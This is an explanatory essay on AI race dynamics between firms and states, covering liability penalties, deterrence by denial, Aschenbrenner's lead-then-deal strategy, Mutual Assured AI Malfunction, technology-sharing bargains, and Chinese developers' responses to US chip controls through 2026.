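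Tan (2025) argues in *The Suicide Region* that such a race can end only if firms bear the cost of the ruin they cause. In the example with a 15% risk, if the firm responsible for a catastrophe also had to pay a penalty above about 433, it would do better to stop even if its rival was certain to race. But a firm could hardly pay after a catastrophe that destroyed it, so a government would have to collect the money beforehand, perhaps by making firms buy insurance.

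A penalty would not remove every reason to race. Gan separates the incentive to race into impatience, the danger a firm imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. Liability deals most directly with the danger to others.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can also benefit from a credible commitment to move more slowly, because its rivals then slow down too. They expect that a public project designed to put safety first could have a similar effect. Giving each firm more resources can reduce the risk in some markets, especially those with few firms, because firms can then put more into both speed and safety.

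### Does racing defeat itself?

Some writers argue that the usual reasons for racing towards very powerful AI are reasons not to race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. These assumptions might lead the United States to race, but if both are true, they argue, a race would make war between great powers more likely, increase the risk of losing control of the technology and undermine liberal democracy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

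Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. The firms in the table face the same dilemma when the risk is 10% or higher. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race, using payoffs that include the chance that the winner loses control.

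In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race would be unsafe even if AI followed its developers' intentions. People could still misuse an obedient system, rivals could start a war to prevent its completion, and competition could lead humans to gradually hand over control to AI. Dealing with these dangers would require laws and agreements, which take time.

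Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If a race doubled the speed of development, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of AI systems before the next one replaced it. Tests for dangerous abilities would be less useful too, because a developer that could not risk stopping would be unable to act on the results. Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need more capable systems, both to study and to help with the work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true of technical problems but doubt that it applies to political ones.

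They also question how much a state would gain by winning. A small lead might not bring military dominance, and a rival could steal the leading system or sabotage its development. They illustrate the argument by adjusting the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

| | Usual case for racing | After allowing for the dangers | After also doubting the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
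| Neither side racing | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both racing | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Holding back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that only the order of these numbers matters. In the last column, racing is no longer better in every case, because a state gets 3 either way if its rival holds back. But if there is any chance that the rival will race, the state still does better by racing. The payoffs alone therefore do not show that racing is against a state's interest.

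The argument also requires that a state can influence its rival's choice. Suppose the rival would hold back 50% of the time if the state held back, but only 20% of the time if the state raced. If the numbers in the last column are treated as real values, holding back is worth 1.5 on average and racing is worth 1.4. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing can provoke a rival, and they wrote in 2025 that states were not yet in a race to AGI. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

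The strongest reply is that evidence of a shared disaster restrains only competitors that believe it and expect their rivals to believe it. In the example where the catastrophe is a loss of 1,000, a firm that puts the risk at 15% would like both firms to stop. If its rival puts the risk at 5%, the rival will race whatever happens, so the worried firm should race too. It would make the same choice if it did not know that its rival was just as worried. A private warning to each firm might therefore change nothing, while an accident that everybody saw, and knew that everybody else had seen, might persuade both to stop.

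Roussel and colleagues show that self-interest can lead states to pause, but hostility makes this harder. If a firm considered a rival's safe victory as bad as a catastrophe, it would need to be 86% confident that the rival would stop, instead of 30%, before pausing itself. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model calls this level of hostility full enmity. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge a similar limit to deterring a race by threatening sabotage. They say this can work only if the main competitors already believe in it.

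## Can making victory look unattainable restrain a rival state in AI?

A state that does not fear the technology itself may still hold back if it expects a rival to stop it from winning. This is deterrence by denial. In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), the political scientist Glenn Snyder contrasted it with deterrence by punishment, in which an attacker might get what it wanted but would suffer for it afterwards.

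In the rule for staying or quitting, denial mainly lowers a state's chance of winning, while punishment increases what it stands to lose by competing. Suppose a state has a 20% chance at a prize worth 100 and still has to spend 10, so its expected gain from staying is 10. A rival could make it quit by cutting its chance to 5% or by threatening a punishment with an expected loss of 15. Either would turn that gain into a loss of 5. If the state dreads defeat so much that winning is worth 300 to it, neither would make it quit. The rival would have to cut its chance to about 3% or raise the expected loss from punishment above 50.

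Zilincik and Sweijs (2023), in *Beyond deterrence*, list several advantages of denial. It is easier for a state to show that it can block an attack than to prove that it would retaliate, and its defences are still useful if the attack comes. A lead in AI is also useful if the rival keeps competing. But a lead is harder to demonstrate than a missile defence, because the demonstration may help the rival catch up.

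Denial can also provoke the rival. According to prospect theory, people will risk more to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Zilincik and Sweijs infer that a state may fight harder when it stands to lose capabilities than when it learns that using them would gain it nothing. By this reasoning, taking away a rival's chips would provoke it more than making its AI less useful, for example by fixing software flaws the AI could exploit. But Zilincik and Sweijs also suggest that losing capabilities can make leaders despondent and less willing to fight. They illustrate these ideas with historical examples and do not test which reaction is more common.

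### Build a lead, then offer a deal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the United States and its allies to build a lead of about two years over China. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series Situational Awareness, he proposes offering China and other adversaries a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. They would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence. In return, the United States would share the technology's peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in their affairs. He expects the adversaries to agree because they would know they could not win.

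Aschenbrenner considers an earlier treaty unrealistic. If a lead of a few months could be decisive, each side would be tempted to break the treaty and fear that the other was about to do so. A long lead would also let the United States give up some of it for safety, for instance by delaying development for six months at a critical moment.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something similar in a 2024 essay calling for an "entente" of democracies. In the passage that *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes, the coalition would use AI to gain military superiority (the "stick") and would offer to share AI's benefits with countries that support it (the "carrot"). He hoped that even its worst adversaries would eventually be better off accepting the offer and giving up the competition.

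Anthropic developed this argument in *2028* (2026), which calls for policies that could lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months. The company expects talks with China on AI safety to go best when the United States has a large advantage. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit commercially from the restrictions it recommends.

The main danger of this strategy is that the losing state panics. Aschenbrenner himself warns of last-ditch military attempts at sabotage, and expects the losing state to have a strong incentive to disable its rival's computing clusters before the rival's lead becomes irreversible. Japan's leaders chose war in 1941 partly because they expected their position to get worse.

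Whether the losing state accepts a deal depends on how much it trusts the winner. Suppose a deal is worth −20 to the losing state if the winner keeps it and −100 if the winner breaks it. If the state instead attacks the leader's project, it has a 30% chance of restoring the balance, which is worth 0, and failure is worth −100. The attack is therefore worth −70 on average, so the state should take the deal if it sees at least a 37.5% chance that the winner will keep its word. If the attack had a 50% chance of success, that threshold would rise to 62.5%. A larger lead may make sabotage less likely to succeed, but it also gives the winner less reason to keep its promises.

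The moment for offering the deal may never come. Anthropic expects the two countries to keep competing for advantage without either winning for good, so it considers the word "race" misleading. In May 2026 it put the American lead at several months or more, far short of the two years Aschenbrenner had in mind.

Leads in AI have also been short-lived. Abiri notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. But a small difference in test scores can hide a larger lead if the tests have become too easy or companies keep their best models private.

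Other critics reject the strategy's aim. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, argues that the strategy would harm American national security, regardless of its ethics. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that describing AI as a struggle for national survival makes a dangerous race more likely. If that is right, a government that announces its plan to win may prompt other states to compete instead of discouraging them.

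### Threaten to sabotage any bid for dominance

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes making victory unattainable for the leader as well. Under this proposal, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, if any state tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage its project, for instance with a cyberattack.

The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would launch a nuclear attack because the other could destroy it in return. But sabotaging an AI project mainly prevents a rival from succeeding, whereas nuclear retaliation punishes it. Sabotage could therefore work even against a state that was willing to suffer for victory, as long as the sabotage succeeded.

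The AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, a summary from Hendrycks's organization, suggests that the threat alone might be enough to restrain a rival. To keep the arrangement stable, states would need to set clear rules about escalation, let others see their AI infrastructure, and build data centres away from cities.

Critics ask what would count as a bid for dominance, since a data centre that trains a medical model may look much like one that trains a military system. Suppose one large project in ten is a bid for dominance, and that a warning sign appears in 90% of these projects and 20% of the others. If a state attacked whenever it saw the sign, two in three of its attacks would hit projects that were not bids for dominance. A rival that gave up its own bid would still face a 20% chance of attack, so it would gain less by holding back. If inspections cut false alarms from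 20% to 2%, only one attack in six would be mistaken, and a rival that held back would face a 2% chance of attack.

Sabotage might also start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a preventive war particularly plausible when the leader cannot credibly promise not to dominate its rivals.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that powerful states would probably threaten to sabotage such projects anyway, because they would see the projects as a threat to their survival. On this view, governments can only choose whether to manage these threats of sabotage with agreed rules. But the rules would not help much if a state lost the ability to find or reach its rival's project. A state that expected to lose that ability soon would have a reason to attack early.

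### Share technology in return for restraint

A leader could also offer the laggard knowledge in exchange for stopping. Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled such a deal in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. In their model, two states do research that produces useful discoveries at random. Any discovery may be transformative AI, which ends the race. Research also causes occasional accidents that harm both states.

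Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to racing. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and the leader no longer has to worry about being overtaken. Accidents also become rarer, because only one state is trying new things.

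In one numerical example, the deal works only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind.

| Discoveries behind | Would the laggard keep the deal? | Would the leader keep it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | No, it has a good chance of winning | Yes | Race |
| Two | Yes | Yes | Deal |
| Three or more | Yes | No, the laggard is too little of a threat | Race |

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It occurs when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep doing research. If those discoveries are worth less, a laggard that is far enough behind quits without being offered anything in return. If accidents are harmful enough, the leader may keep sharing however far ahead it is, just to stop the laggard from experimenting.

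Higher stakes can make a deal easier to reach. In the example, losing the race costs a state four times as much as winning would gain it. If the two amounts were equal, the laggard would accept the deal however far behind it was, but the leader would have so little to fear from losing that it would refuse to share.

A leader trying to keep a laggard from racing may do better to share knowledge than to pay cash. If the leader paid cash, the gap would keep growing until the laggard was no longer a threat, and the leader could then stop paying. The laggard can foresee this and would start racing before it fell that far behind. The leader can foresee that too, so the deal may collapse at the start. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats.

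This is a problem for the plan to build a decisive lead first. Aschenbrenner would make the offer once victory was clear, but in the example the leader no longer wants to share by then, and the laggard can no longer force it to. A promise to share benefits is most credible while the laggard could still cause trouble.

Even the Goldilocks deal protects the laggard only until the race ends. The leader keeps the final discovery, and the model does not cover how the leader treats the laggard afterwards. A state that fears domination might therefore refuse a deal that the model predicts it would accept.

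Stafford and Trager compare their deal with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which offered civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. About 40 countries could build these weapons but only nine have them, partly because of the treaty and partly because some states relied on an ally's protection. But some research they cite found that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons.

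### How Chinese developers responded to chip controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It wanted to limit what China could build, whether or not China believed it could win, so the controls are only an indirect test of deterrence by denial.

Some Chinese developers have spoken frankly about their chances. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated at most a 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years. Tang Jie, the founder of the AI company Zhipu, warned that the gap might be widening.

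Anthropic reports similar worries among other Chinese executives. It says that the people in China who call the controls futile are mainly officials and state media, who probably hope to influence American policy. But executives have their own motives, since a company that blames a shortage of chips can ask for government help and excuse a weak model. Their companies' behaviour is better evidence:

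- **Domestic chips.** Chinese companies have turned to chips from Huawei and other local suppliers. Anthropic cites an analysis that expects Huawei to produce 4% as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.
- **Foreign computing.** Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained their flagship models on American chips in South-East Asia, according to a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic cites. American law covered the sale of chips but not their use from abroad. Smugglers also brought chips into China. Prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion.
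- **Distillation.** Some developers trained their models on the outputs of stronger American ones. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.
- **Open models.** DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot released models that anyone can download. This can win users for a company that lacks the chips to serve them all itself. Anthropic says that Chinese developers are now keeping more of their best models private.
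- **Changed goals.** The start-up 01.AI stopped training very large models around the beginning of 2025 and turned to business software. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, thought that only large companies could afford to continue.

The controls did not cause all of this. China was investing heavily in its chip industry years before the controls began, and 01.AI also faced strong Chinese competitors. Developers anywhere might use distillation because it is cheap.

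Sources also disagree about how much distillation helped. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report from November 2026, quotes an unnamed American official as saying that the US government saw distillation as the main reason the gap was narrowing. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Either way, distillation weakens the case for a technology-sharing deal, because a laggard that can copy the leader's discoveries has less reason to give up anything for them.

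### Lost capacity or lost will?

Chip controls can slow a competitor without persuading it to stop. A developer that is short of chips but still wants to compete looks for substitutes and would speed up again if the controls ended, whereas one that had lost the will to compete would move its money elsewhere even if it could buy all the chips it wanted.

A new American rule could reduce Chinese capacity considerably. Since 19 November 2026, advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have needed a licence (the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

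*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a November 2026 report in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources as saying that Moonshot would expect the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to overseas computing. If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would fall another six months behind every year. It would fall behind more slowly if each release brought a larger improvement.

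Moonshot's forecast is evidence of lost capacity, but the company would still be trying to build better models, with fewer chips. The forecast assumes a complete loss of access. The rule was about two weeks old in early December 2026, so its actual effect was not yet clear.

Most leading Chinese developers also seem to have lost capacity rather than the will to compete. They rent data centres abroad and risk American sanctions to copy better models, which companies that had given up would be unlikely to do. Lin's low estimate did not imply that Alibaba should quit, because a company can profit from AI without overtaking OpenAI. 01.AI is the clearest case of withdrawal, but it cited cost as the reason. As in other countries, smaller developers may have given up without announcing it.

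The Chinese government even gave up some capacity by choice. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2025 that regulators had told companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. The order makes sense if China expected a long competition and wanted to depend less on American suppliers. A government that cared only about catching up quickly would probably have let companies buy the chip.

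China also tried to build the chipmaking equipment it lacked. Anthropic argues that Chinese chipmakers cannot challenge the American lead without extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of such a machine. The government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, although people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Export controls may therefore have made China more determined to make its own chips while reducing its capacity to train models.

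Lost capacity may still make an agreement easier to reach. In the main example of *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower is six months behind and gets about four-fifths of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stopped, those ideas would help less as the gap closed, and the follower would need 12 months to catch up. It would need only 4.4 months if it had as much computing power as the leader.

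This matters because each side needs time to respond if the other secretly breaks a pause. In the same model, deterring the better-equipped follower from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the weaker one. Even with the weaker follower, a voluntary pause can last only about 19 months, because catching up in secret gets faster as computing power grows. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last almost 32 months. These figures come from an invented scenario, but they suggest that chip controls could be useful without convincing China that it has lost.

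### Was China racing to general AI?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that American talk of a race to general AI went further than the evidence about China supported. If that is right, Chinese restraint before 2025 would not show that deterrence had worked, because China may not have been racing in the first place.

The evidence since then is stronger for Chinese companies than for the state. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said artificial general intelligence (AGI) was certain to come and the ultimate goal was superintelligence. DeepSeek had already said it was aiming for AGI. Companies have also rented foreign chips and distilled models on a large scale, which shows that they are trying hard to stay near the frontier.

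But Alibaba's spending was modest for a company racing to superintelligence. In February 2025 it had promised at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, for computing and AI over three years. Meta alone planned to spend more than that in 2025.

The Chinese government has said since 2017 that it wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, but leading in AI can mean many things. Its "AI+" plan of August 2025 focuses on spreading AI through the economy and aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military is buying commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. A government can do all of this without trying to be the first to build general AI.

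Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument therefore still looks plausible for the Chinese government but does not describe China's leading AI companies well. The government could be funding a secret programme, could adopt the companies' goal later, or could decide to race because the United States appeared to be racing.

A Chinese cybersecurity analyst's reaction to an Anthropic model hints at how a public lead might affect this decision. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, which could find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself. The analyst, whom Anthropic quotes, wrote that China was "still sharpening" its swords while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. The remark expresses alarm, but alarm might lead a government either to race harder or to seek an agreement, and one analyst's reaction cannot show which China would choose.

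### What survey experiments have not tested

No published survey experiment appears to have tested whether people support an AI race less when they learn that their country cannot win it. The nearest example may be a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe. Some participants read a nationalist message about competition with China, while others read about the risks of an arms race or about humanity's common interests. None of the messages described the race as lost. On average, participants favoured both more investment in military AI and cooperation with China, and most did not seem to see a conflict between the two.

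In a direct test, researchers could randomly assign people to be told that their country was three months behind, three years behind or certain to lose. They could also vary what losing would mean, since people who expected fair treatment might be more willing to stop than people who expected domination. They could then ask separately about support for more spending, a treaty and sabotage, because someone who no longer supported racing might support an attack instead.

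Such a survey would still be weak evidence of how the Chinese government would act. Its leaders have information that the public lacks, and they do not have to win competitive national elections. Experiments with officials would be more relevant, but participants might hide their views on a matter of national security.
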